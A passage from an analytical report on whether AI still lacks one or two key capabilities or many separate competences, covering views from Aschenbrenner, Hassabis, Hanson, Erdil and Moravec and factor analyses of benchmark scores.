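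Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that models already have much of the necessary intelligence and that developers need to "unhobble" it by removing the limits that keep it from being useful. Patel described these limits to Erdil and Besiroglu. Developers had trained models on text without giving them practice with email or office chat, had not let them think before answering, and had given them a few minutes' worth of background on jobs that people take months to learn. Removing a limit ought to be easier than creating a new ability. Patel added that turning a text predictor into ChatGPT had taken only about 1% more computation, and that training models to reason had also used a small share.

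Besiroglu replied that someone could have said the same about AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned its games without human examples. They could have called it a small AGI that needed only text and some context, but adding those would not have worked. He also thought that reasoning seemed to need few resources only in hindsight. Anyone trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips, tens of trillions of tokens of text and ways to make the model run fast enough to be useful. Patel answered that researchers in 2015 had nothing to start from, whereas now they have a capable base model. Erdil was not persuaded, because AlphaZero had impressed people too, and their attempts to apply its method to mathematics had not worked very well.

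The 1% figure is the cost of the final step, after developers had paid for everything else. It shows that an important capability can be cheap to add once the rest is in place, as the few-capabilities view requires. It doesn't show whether agency can be added cheaply now or needs several more years of groundwork, as Besiroglu suspected.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, described a more basic limitation in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they apply less of what they learn to situations unlike their training.

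These candidates are easier to compare in a single job. Suppose a podcast uses an AI system as a video editor. If Barnett is right, the system starts well but loses track of the episode after a few hours. If Patel is right, it finishes the episode, but its hundredth edit is no better than its first. Aschenbrenner would expect it to do fine once it had the archive, the editing software and time to think. Sutskever would expect it to manage episodes like those in its training but struggle when the host tried something new.

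All four descriptions could fit the same system, which is awkward for the few-capabilities view, because each proponent names one or two missing capabilities but together they name more. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six: hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Its claim that language models have made no progress on any of them goes too far, given that a model has finished a long Pokémon game from raw screenshots, but the list is a fair sample of what people think is missing. The items may overlap, since a system that generalised better would need less data and would probably be more reliable. Nobody yet knows whether the six are separate problems or reflect a smaller number of underlying ones.

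### What Hassabis thinks is missing

Hassabis has repeatedly listed the capabilities he thinks AI still lacks. In a January 2025 interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and complained that models were inconsistent.

A year later, he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". His examples were continual learning, better memory, more selective use of the text a model can consider at once, and better long-term reasoning and planning. Since he listed four, he presumably expects one breakthrough to deliver several of them. He said that enlarging existing systems might be enough, but leaned towards thinking it would not be.

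Hassabis's list kept changing. In April 2026, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. By late May, in an interview with the newsletter The Rundown, he had replaced reasoning with an understanding of the physical world.

Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive that August (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He is now the lab's chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

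Hassabis's forecasts changed much more than his lists of missing pieces. In January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away. At Stanford a few months later he said 2030, give or take a year, and by October he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Outlets disagree about some of the dates he gave in between. His list of missing pieces was no shorter by the end of this period. At Stanford he attributed his confidence to the usefulness of agents and to several technologies coming together sooner than he had expected. That sounds more like partial progress in many areas than a wait for one last breakthrough.

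His lists also concern AGI in a demanding sense, which requires every cognitive ability that humans have, including those of the greatest scientists. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly any job requires a discovery like that, so some of the abilities he counts as missing may matter little to economic output. He nonetheless expects an effect ten times that of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and he told his Stanford audience that it astounds him when economists ask where the growth is.

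### AI-complete problems

The hope that one ability would be enough is much older than these candidates. From the 1980s, AI researchers used the term "AI-complete" for a problem whose solution would amount to solving all the others in AI. They borrowed the idea from NP-completeness, which has an exact meaning in computer science. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick procedure can convert every other problem in the class into it. A fast way to solve one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

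Translation was a popular candidate for AI-completeness. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, discussed the sentence "The box was in the pen." To work out that the pen is a playpen, a translator has to know that boxes are usually too big to fit in writing pens. Since other sentences depend on other facts, good translation seemed to require most of what people know about the world. Many researchers supposed that a machine with all that knowledge could do nearly anything else.

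Language models now handle Bar-Hillel's sentence easily, and they know a great deal about the world. But nobody has a procedure for turning the problem of running a travel agency into one of translating sentences. Barnett remarked that people no longer find AI-completeness particularly enlightening, and Erdil agreed. Researchers solved one supposedly complete problem after another, but this did not solve the rest. A broader problem, such as doing every job that a remote worker could do, would avoid this, but it is complete only because its definition already includes everything else.

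The few-capabilities view does not require any ability to be AI-complete, that is, to bring all the others with it. A capability can be decisive because it is the last one missing when the others are already in place. Continual learning comes closest to AI-completeness, because its supporters expect it to bring other abilities along. They have no proof like those for NP-complete problems, so the claim depends on how well machine learners turn out to learn.

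### Would the same argument have worked in 2010?

Erdil's objection that people could have said "one or two things left" in 2010 is partly about the poor record of earlier candidates, such as the common sense that Yann LeCun's questions tested. That record does not rule out that a later candidate is the last. Suppose AI needs ten major capabilities, and before each one arrives, someone announces that it is the last. The first nine announcements are wrong and the tenth is right, even though the record is at its worst by then. Nine wrong announcements show that AI needs more than nine capabilities, but not whether it needs one more or fifty.

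The record does cast doubt on choosing candidates by looking for the most obvious failures in current models. This method will nearly always identify one or two missing capabilities, whether two remain or twenty, because the worst failures make the others hard to see. We therefore learn almost nothing from it about the true number. Defenders of the few-capabilities view need a reason to think their list is complete, and the main one they have offered is the evolutionary argument.

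They can fairly say that 2010 was different. Computers then could not reliably name the objects in a photograph, hold a conversation or write a short program to order, so anyone who said that only one or two things remained had to overlook obvious failures. Some of today's candidates were also identified decades ago. Psychologists reported in the late 1980s that neural networks tend to lose old skills when trained on new ones, and planning has been a branch of AI research since the 1960s. This counts against Erdil's impression that people notice a competence only when its absence starts to hold AI back. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, since researchers had also known for decades that translation was difficult, and many other problems remained after they solved it.

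## The argument that intelligence consists of many separate competences

Past candidates for the last missing capability turned out not to be the last, which is weak evidence that many competences remain. Three independent arguments give the many-competences view better support. Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, argues from the structure of the brain and from the way technology usually improves. Erdil argues from the history of AI, where each success has exposed a weakness that nobody had thought to list. The third argument, which began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, concerns the skills that evolution has had longest to refine.

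### A brain full of tools

Hanson, who spent nine years in AI research, treats "intelligence" as a name for being good, on average, at many mental tasks. In a 2014 post, he argued that the brain does well at so many tasks because it contains a great many modules, each doing a limited job, and that most tasks need many modules working together. A machine with the same breadth would probably need thousands of good modules.

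Each of these modules helps with many jobs rather than corresponding to a particular one. A reader of a later post by Hanson compared them to the tools in a toolbox, each of which is useful for many projects, such as building a wardrobe or a chest of drawers.

The more modules intelligence has, the less any one improvement can raise overall ability. If all modules contribute equally, making one of them twice as good raises the total by 10% when there are ten modules, but by only 0.1% when there are a thousand. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, this was Hanson's main reason for doubting that a few more innovations would produce human-level AI.

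People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Hanson argues that this need not reflect a single underlying ability, because the same pattern would appear if mental modules varied independently but different tasks shared some of them. Suppose there are 100 independent modules and each test depends equally on 60 of them, picked at random. Two tests then share 36 modules on average, which gives a correlation of about 0.6 between people's scores on them.

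On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggested why evolution might have produced such a brain. A single-celled organism makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one environment. This uses extra resources, but the surplus makes it easier for random mutation to produce something useful. His example is logic gates, the basic parts of a computer circuit. Four gates are enough to turn four inputs into four outputs in every possible way, but evolution is less likely to get stuck with sixteen. A brain with a similar surplus could do most tasks in several different ways, which would help to explain why losing even half of it need not greatly reduce what a person can do.

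Hanson also answers Yudkowsky's argument from the short path between apes and humans. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said that our ancestors probably became somewhat better at watching others, copying them and controlling their own movements. Together these modest gains crossed a threshold that let people accumulate know-how from one generation to the next, and the rest of the change came from culture, without any grand new mechanism.

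This answer is a larger concession than it might seem, because a mind with thousands of modules could still have a sudden effect on the world if a few modest improvements could change everything once the other parts were in place. Hanson accepts that there may be thresholds at which a system has just enough tools to do some important job, but he thinks progress will otherwise be fairly continuous.

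### The betterness explosion

In his 2011 post *The Betterness Explosion*, reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson imagined somebody discovering a grand theory of "betterness". The discoverer uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to improve the theory. After several rounds of this, the person can win any election or war. Nobody worries about this, because no single property seems to make a joke, a business and an army better. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is much the same sort of word. Making something broadly smarter means improving a wide range of its abilities, and theories that help with many abilities at once are rare.

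One reader objected on Overcoming Bias that better examples of everything from tea to planets share no mechanism, whereas a common set of mechanisms could well produce all kinds of intelligent behaviour. I.Q. tests and job interviews may lump different things together under one word, but brains are physical objects and might still work in one main way. The comparison shows that the word "intelligence" is no evidence for a common mechanism, though the word isn't evidence against one either.

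Hanson's post contains an exception that matters more for today's AI. No theory of betterness could improve a great many abilities at once, but removing a restriction can, as when someone stops taking a drug that left them hardly able to think. Aschenbrenner makes almost the same claim when he says that developers need only "unhobble" existing models. If a model has most of the abilities of an office worker but forgets everything overnight, the lack of memory is rather like the drug. If it lacks most of those abilities, memory would let it remember its mistakes but would not supply what is missing. We cannot determine from Hanson's argument which of these cases describes current models.

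### Big steps and small ones

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few large advances supply most of it, which he believes is rare. The performance of the best locomotives since about 1800, for example, rose fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Large advances also tend to need many small ones before they work, and they tend to help mainly one industry. He told Open Philanthropy that Google's software gave it a great advantage in its own industry but a tiny one relative to the world economy. He expects intelligence to have such "industries" too.

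Hanson proposed using citations to check whether AI differs from other fields. If a few breakthroughs account for most of a field's progress, the papers that reported them should receive an unusually large share of its citations. A paper in *Science* reported that the distribution of citations follows the same curve in most disciplines once each article's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. In 2018, Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would follow this curve too, and said that a clear departure from it could change his mind.

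But a measure that gives the same result in nearly every field may be unable to detect a field that is different. Hanson partly recognized this, adding within days that citations might depend only on how an advance ranks within its field, in which case the best paper of a dull year would be cited as often as a revolutionary one. He thought this unlikely, and suggested looking at patents as well.

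Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what to conclude from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, which learned Go by playing against itself and used nothing that people had worked out about the game. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that the new program played better than the old one even though it was simpler, with one neural network instead of two. He took this as evidence that a good design matters more than accumulated knowledge. Hanson answered that one big advance is weak evidence, just as one big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, and that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

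In the AI Impacts interview, he described a more direct test. Researchers could build systems with different architectures, or overall designs, and measure how much the choice affects performance. If it changes performance by 10%, architecture is worth some attention but won't decide when human-level AI arrives. If it changes performance by a factor of 10 or 100, one team could suddenly get far ahead. In his experience, good systems were good because somebody had done a lot of work on the details.

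Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) came close to running this test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured how much less computation the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, needs than an older design, the LSTM, to predict text equally well. Most of the smaller refinements they tested cut computation by less than half. The transformer saved much more, and its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach the easier of two performance targets, and 29 times as much to reach the harder one.

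Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a saving of 352 times, out of a total of 3,360 times that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Because such savings multiply, their shares have to be worked out with logarithms:

log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 0.72

The transformer thus accounted for about 72% of the gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed a further 3.7-fold gain, bringing the combined share of the two advances to 88%.

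If this is right, architecture has easily passed Hanson's threshold. His other condition may also hold, since the transformer came out in the same year as AlphaGo Zero. But the figure for 2023 is extrapolated from tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters each. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to published results, estimated that the transformer gave about a sevenfold saving in computation, or roughly 20% of nine years of progress. It added that this estimate could be too low if the design also made it easier to use more computation.

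Even a 352-fold saving in computation was not the sudden leap that Hanson was arguing against. Developers of notable models were increasing their computation about 4.1-fold a year, so a little over four years of ordinary growth would have produced the same gain. The saving was also much smaller when the transformer was new, perhaps 77-fold, and it grew only as developers used more computation. Hanson seems to have been wrong about how much architecture can matter, but partly right that the change would feel gradual.

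### One learner with many modules

The transformer poses a further problem for Hanson's argument, because the same design can learn to handle text, images and sound. Open Philanthropy's staff put a more general version of this objection to him in 2016. They found it plausible that a small number of insights would let an AI learn quickly how to improve in many areas. On this view, the finished system might be very complicated, but a few learning methods would have produced that complexity.

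Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes a similar objection from Rohin Shah, who was reviewing a proposal by Eric Drexler. Drexler expected advanced AI to take the form of many separate services. Shah replied that the lesson of deep learning was the opposite. Developers had once divided a problem such as recognising speech into stages and built each by hand, but a single network that learned the whole task "end to end" usually worked better eventually. He accepted that more structured systems would arrive first, because they need less computation, but expected unified ones to overtake them at most tasks.

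Hanson thought this greatly exaggerated. He wrote that the best learning systems of the day still had a lot of structure, and that systems of much wider scope would need a lot more. People have often overestimated how easy it is to build huge programs without much internal organisation, just as Marx and Engels overestimated how easily a few huge firms could run an economy. He also argued on Overcoming Bias that a machine able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a firm's, so a program that plays Go is a poor guide to what such a machine would look like.

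He also makes an argument about structure. Most programs spend most of their time running a few lines of code. A brain runs everything in parallel, so the equivalent of those lines would take up most of its volume. A scientist could understand 90% of the brain as one simple structure repeated many times and still not know how it works, since the rest might contain a great many rarely used parts that the brain needs. The uniform look of the cortex is therefore weaker evidence that the mind is simple than it seems.

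The evidence so far mostly supports Shah. One language model now does the work of many older, specialised programs. Hanson can fairly point to the notes, tools and other software that developers put around these models, such as the zoom tool that helped Claude in Pokémon Red. But Claude Fable 5 later finished a similar game with no navigation aids, which suggests that some of these additions were temporary substitutes for a better model.

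A reader of Hanson's post on AlphaGo Zero proposed two kinds of evidence that could decide the matter. Scientists might come to agree that the human brain is simple and uniform, or AI systems might keep getting more capable over a long period without getting more complicated. In the second case, each new insight would replace a collection of hand-made parts with something the system learns for itself. There would still be many competences, in the sense that a system could have some and lack others, but researchers would need far fewer inventions than Hanson's count of modules suggests.

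### Weaknesses that appear one at a time

Erdil argues, without relying on any theory of the brain, that an AI system has to overcome every obstacle before it can do a job, but an observer sees mainly the one stopping it now. One example is LeCun's common-sense questions, such as where a cup standing on a book goes when somebody pulls the book across the table. While models got such questions wrong, it was natural to think the missing ability was a grasp of everyday physics. Once they could answer, it became clear that they were also bad at carrying out plans. They had been bad at it all along, but this hardly mattered while they were failing at simpler things.

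Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox* makes the same argument with driverless cars. A car that cannot stay in its lane will never travel far enough to meet windblown rubbish, and one that cannot deal with rubbish will not travel far enough to meet a fire engine blocking the street. Engineers knew from the start that driving would involve odd situations, but nobody seems to have predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into a construction site and stop in wet concrete. According to the essay, the cars were still not ready sixteen years after a promising 2007 competition, despite having travelled millions of miles without a driver.

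Self-driving cars now carry passengers on public roads, which is useful evidence of how one such case turned out. There were far more obstacles than enthusiasts had expected, and working through them took well over a decade. But developers did eventually overcome them, or at least the remaining ones became rare enough for companies to tolerate. Developers can find a new problem every month and still be nearly finished, provided the problems keep getting less serious, as when a car gets stuck in wet concrete rather than failing to stay in its lane.

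Barnett thought something like this was happening to language models. People kept proposing tests meant to expose what models could not do, and models kept passing them. He mentioned GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. As he remembered it, models' scores rose in about a year from barely better than guessing to higher than those of the experts hired for comparison. He thought developers were improving models' general ability to reason rather than fixing narrow faults one at a time. If so, the latest failures may be small defects that more of the same training will fix.

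Erdil replied that the puzzles new models fail are no harder for a person than the old ones were. In his conversation with Barnett, he used this to reject the idea that models develop as a person does, from toddler to schoolchild to doctoral student. A student who has mastered calculus can usually count, but a model can solve a hundred easy puzzles and fail the next. Erdil concluded that nobody could predict from the list of solved puzzles when models would be able to do everything.

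The transfer test is the way to find out who is right. Erdil's list could be very long if, for example, training a model to stop wasting money in the password game doesn't improve its stock orders in a simulated shop. Counting new failures can't settle the question, because one underlying fault can cause many of them.

*The AI Progress Paradox* compares AI's exam results to a tennis player's titles. Winning many tennis tournaments doesn't suggest that the player will soon win the Tour de France. In 2023, nearly everything models did well was work that a new employee could do in the first five minutes, without background knowledge of the job and without going back to revise. Models have since learned to do much longer tasks, at least in programming. That looks more like winning in a different sport, and it should make people who believe intelligence consists of many separate competences less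 confident in that view.

Erdil said he would change his mind if he saw fast, steady improvement on a measure of agency that he trusted, or if models suddenly got much better at Pokémon, ideally at games whose walkthroughs were not in their training data. Claude's wins in 2026 meet the basic Pokémon condition but not the stricter one about walkthroughs, because the internet is full of advice about both games.

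### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He thought this was because animals have had about a billion years to perfect perception and movement, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing and walking that they find them easy. Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because the much older abilities to perceive and move support it.

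Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find hard, such as playing chess, are often easier to build into machines than skills people find easy, such as walking and seeing. It supports the many-competences view by suggesting that AI's successes are a biased sample of the skills that make up intelligence. If AI has acquired the skills that evolution did little to refine, the ones it still lacks will tend to be the difficult ones.

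Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, noticed that a skill's evolutionary age does not fully explain how hard it is for computers. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information with one another far faster than people do. Erdil therefore added a second condition, that the skill must also have been valuable enough for natural selection to keep improving it. An animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly, so communication improved slowly until humans had culture. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact, and it would be easy to invent a similar one for most skills that did not fit.

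In the essay, Erdil also makes the argument he later put to Barnett, that people differ little in the skills evolution has refined most. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. He argues that a skill should be relatively easy for machines when the best people are far ahead of everyone else, although people usually take such a gap as a sign that the skill is difficult.

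Barnett's main example is chess. Computers needed a roughly 100,000-fold improvement in computing and software combined to get from the level of a medium club player, rated about 1200, to that of a world champion, rated about 2800. Yet the champion's brain is about the same size as the club player's and uses about as much energy. A gap this large between people suggests that evolution never optimised the brain for chess. Barnett contrasted chess with assembling IKEA furniture, which nearly everyone can do, though some people are quicker or more patient. A robot that could do it in an ordinary living room would impress him.

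The chess figures exaggerate the natural difference between the players because they do not hold training time fixed, as Erdil's essay says such comparisons should. A world champion has usually studied the game since childhood, whereas many club players spend only a few hours a week on it. The factor of 100,000 also describes how chess programs improved, and human players may improve quite differently.

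People can also differ little at a task because it is too simple for anyone to be much better than anyone else. Almost every adult can avoid losing at noughts and crosses, and the game is just as simple for a computer. Fluent speech is a harder case for Erdil's rule, because nearly everyone learns to talk, yet AI learned to use language well before it could handle furniture. Erdil treats language as intermediate, newer than muscle control and older than chess, and says that his rule is only one signal among several. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the rule difficult to refute.

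### What happened to vision and robots

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a broader criticism in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He says nobody has ever tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is. Others are too hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading certain ancient scripts. AI researchers find neither kind interesting and seldom discuss them. They mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes what is hard for people seem to be the opposite of what is hard for computers.

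Narayanan's objection that researchers ignore many tasks works well against the popular version of the rule, in which anything hard for humans is easy for AI. It is weaker against Erdil's view that difficulty for humans and difficulty for machines would correlate if natural selection had optimized all human abilities equally. The objection also matters less for economic questions, because much of what Narayanan says researchers ignore isn't paid work. Employers rarely pay anyone to judge the brightness of a picture, and no one is employed to do tasks that are impossible for humans. Testing the rule on a representative sample of paid tasks would still be worthwhile.

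Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision. Moravec's paradox implies that vision should be among the last things AI learns, because sight is ancient, animals depend on it and people differ little in it. People used to cite vision as proof of the paradox. In about 2012 and 2013, object recognition improved dramatically when researchers trained neural networks on graphics chips. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but there hadn't been enough computing power to make them work.

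Erdil can answer that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s and took another sixty years to outline the cats in a photograph, the order he would expect. Recognising objects also proved to be only part of seeing, as Claude's long search for the floor switches in Pokémon suggests. But a forecaster who relied on the paradox in 2010 would have expected vision to stay difficult for a long time and been badly surprised. The paradox may help to rank skills, but it gives little idea of how many years lie between them.

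Robotics has also had mixed results in 2026. Driverless cars and lorries are on public roads, and Narayanan describes the cars as already much safer than human drivers. Driving requires perception and practical judgement, both of which should be difficult for AI on Moravec's account, but it is physically simple because the machine only has to steer, accelerate and brake. Progress has been slower on work that requires hands and legs. At the start of the year, Narayanan still listed football as easy for people and hard for AI, and treated household robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers as an open question. There is not yet a serious counterexample to Erdil's forecast that the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later than that of programmers.

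However, other explanations predict the same order. Programmers have published a great deal of code for models to learn from, whereas nobody has recorded plumbers' movements in similar detail. Erdil himself counts the supply of data as a separate cause. Narayanan suggests that quick and accurate feedback matters most. A program can play millions of games of chess and learn at once who won, but it cannot write millions of legal arguments and find out which are good. If data or feedback is the obstacle, a company that finds a cheap way to supply it could make fast progress with robots, however long hands took to evolve. This is why Narayanan calls it false comfort to assume that robots will improve slowly.

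A comparison of speeds gives Erdil's argument some further support. In 2025, Erdil estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at research tasks that require an agent to plan and search. The more people take a skill for granted, the smaller AI's advantage seems to be. The estimates are rough, and agents have improved since, but the differences are so large that the order is probably right.

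Even if Moravec and Erdil are right about all this, they have shown only that some competences are hard to build, not that there are many. A proponent of the few-capabilities view could accept the whole argument and say that AI lacks just one thing, the practical intelligence that people share with other animals.

A calculation in Erdil's essay makes this reply more plausible. Erdil estimates that the human genome holds roughly 400 megabytes of information. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and recording each in a single byte would take 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Genes therefore cannot store the skills themselves. They can encode the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the rest. The long evolution of perception and movement would then have mostly produced better ways of learning, and a developer who discovered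 one of these might get a whole family of skills from it.

Yet the genome also has room for Hanson's toolbox. Even if only a tenth of the genome concerned the brain, that would leave about 10 kilobytes for each of 4,000 modules, or a few pages of text. That is far too little to store what a module eventually learns, but it might be enough to specify where the module goes, what it connects to and how it should start learning.

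## Whether the capabilities of AI models improve together

If intelligence has only a few parts, an AI model that is good at one thing should usually be good at most others. If it has many, a model could be excellent at mathematics and very bad at running a shop. Across thousands of results on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, scores mostly rise together. This fits the few-capabilities view, but scores can also rise together for reasons unrelated to how many parts intelligence has.

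### How factor analysis works

Suppose four models, released a year apart, take four tests. These scores are invented.

| Model | Algebra | Coding | Booking travel | Running a shop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 26 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| B | 38 | 32 | 48 | 42 | 40 |
| C | 52 | 58 | 62 | 68 | 60 |
| D | 86 | 84 | 76 | 74 | 80 |

An AI model that does better on one test usually does better on the others. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect linear relationship. In these tests, algebra scores have a correlation of 0.98 with coding scores and 0.89 with scores for running a shop.

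Differences between the models' average scores account for 94% of the variation in the table. The average score on each test is 50, and the squared distances of all sixteen scores from 50 add up to 8,480. If each model had scored its own average on every test, the total would be 8,000, which is 94% of 8,480.

Subtracting each model's average leaves the other 6% of the variation. D's remaining scores are +6, +4, −4 and −6, so it is better at algebra and coding than at practical work, given its overall level. So is A, while B and C are better at practical work. This second dimension accounts for about 5%, and the last 1% follows no obvious pattern.

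Principal component analysis finds such dimensions automatically by computing the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Factor analysis is similar, but it first sets aside variation specific to a single test, such as that caused by badly worded algebra questions, and divides up only the variation the tests share. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor. The analyst must then decide how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, runs the same calculation on random numbers and keeps only the factors that account for more variation than the corresponding random ones.

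A small second dimension can still matter a great deal to a customer. For example, D beats C by 34 points at algebra but by only 6 at running a shop.

### Twelve benchmarks, four of them economic

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether economic ability is separate from general test-taking. It uses data from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every developer's models. On 6 July 2026, 421 model configurations had enough scores on twelve benchmarks to be included. A configuration is a model at one setting, so a model that can reason briefly or at length counts more than once. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

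Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. In GDPval, judges compare professional work. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, models do jobs at the command line. In τ³-Banking, an agent has to follow a bank's procedures, and in τ²-Bench it has to use tools while talking to a simulated customer. Most of the other eight resemble exams, with questions on graduate science, physics problems styled after unsolved ones, or long documents.

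Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. Parallel analysis, which compares the size of each dimension with that found in random data, supported keeping only one factor. The first dimension had a size of 9.53, against 1.79 for random data, while the second had a size of 0.91, against 1.57. The economic benchmarks therefore did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance.

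The 74.5% figure rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept one configuration per model, and to 94.5% when Zhu used rankings instead of scores, so it does not measure the generality of intelligence.

Zhu also examined the three factors that the rule did not support. The four economic benchmarks all loaded on one of them, at 0.50 to 1.01. But so did a harder version of Terminal-Bench (0.82), which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and a general-knowledge test that penalises made-up answers (0.69). If this factor is real, it seems to reflect the ability to act and to know when not to answer as much as anything specifically economic.

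In a second test, Zhu checked whether extra factors help predict scores. He hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven benchmarks. A model's average on those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. With scores rescaled to a variance of 1, the three factors gave a mean squared error 0.037 lower than the average did (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The gain was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

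Those results used linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by cut-off values. The three factors then predicted all four benchmarks worse than the simple average did, increasing the error by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear results deserve more weight, because the tree methods were generally less accurate and 96 cases are few for them. Even so, the three factors' advantage in the linear results is weak evidence, because it is small and reverses with the tree methods.

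It is also not evidence for a separate economic ability, because the three factors improved predictions slightly more for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. Zhu did not try hiding all four economic benchmarks at once, so the eleven predictors of each one always included the other three. We therefore don't know how well exam-like tests alone would predict performance at work.

### One scale for every model

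Epoch AI has put the idea of a single dimension to practical use. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models often have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks by giving each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

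A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model should score 88% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 12% when it is one unit below.

The formula fits well given how simple it is. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on the resulting scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The scale also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI later found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its regularly updated version of the scale. The lowest correlation was only 0.46, and some of the agreement is automatic because the scale is calculated from the same benchmarks.

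The formula's errors show that models specialise somewhat. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second dimension in similar data. The first dimension accounted for about half of the variation, and a higher score on any benchmark raised a model's value on it. Models scored high on the second if they were good at operating a computer and doing simulated office work but poor at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this dimension were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

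This second dimension was barely larger than chance would produce, and the data predate the models of 2026. But it fits Erdil's observation in early 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was among the best models at programming contests, while Anthropic's Sonnet models were better at ordinary software work. Barnett pointed out that employers use contest-like questions in interviews because the two skills go together in people, even though the tasks have little in common. AI models that improve at one may therefore not improve at the other.

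### One factor, three or eight

Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie AI models' test scores. According to Zhu, Ilić and Gignac found one factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, Burnell and colleagues found three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

Some of the difference comes from the tests, since a set with no spatial puzzles cannot produce a spatial factor and a wider set can produce more factors. Some comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that accounts for more variation than an average single test, together with a target for the total variation explained. With 60 models and 44 benchmarks, even random numbers would produce many factors that pass Kaiser's rule. Different rules can also give different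 counts for the same dataset. On Zhu's twelve benchmarks, parallel analysis indicated one factor, while another standard criterion indicated four.

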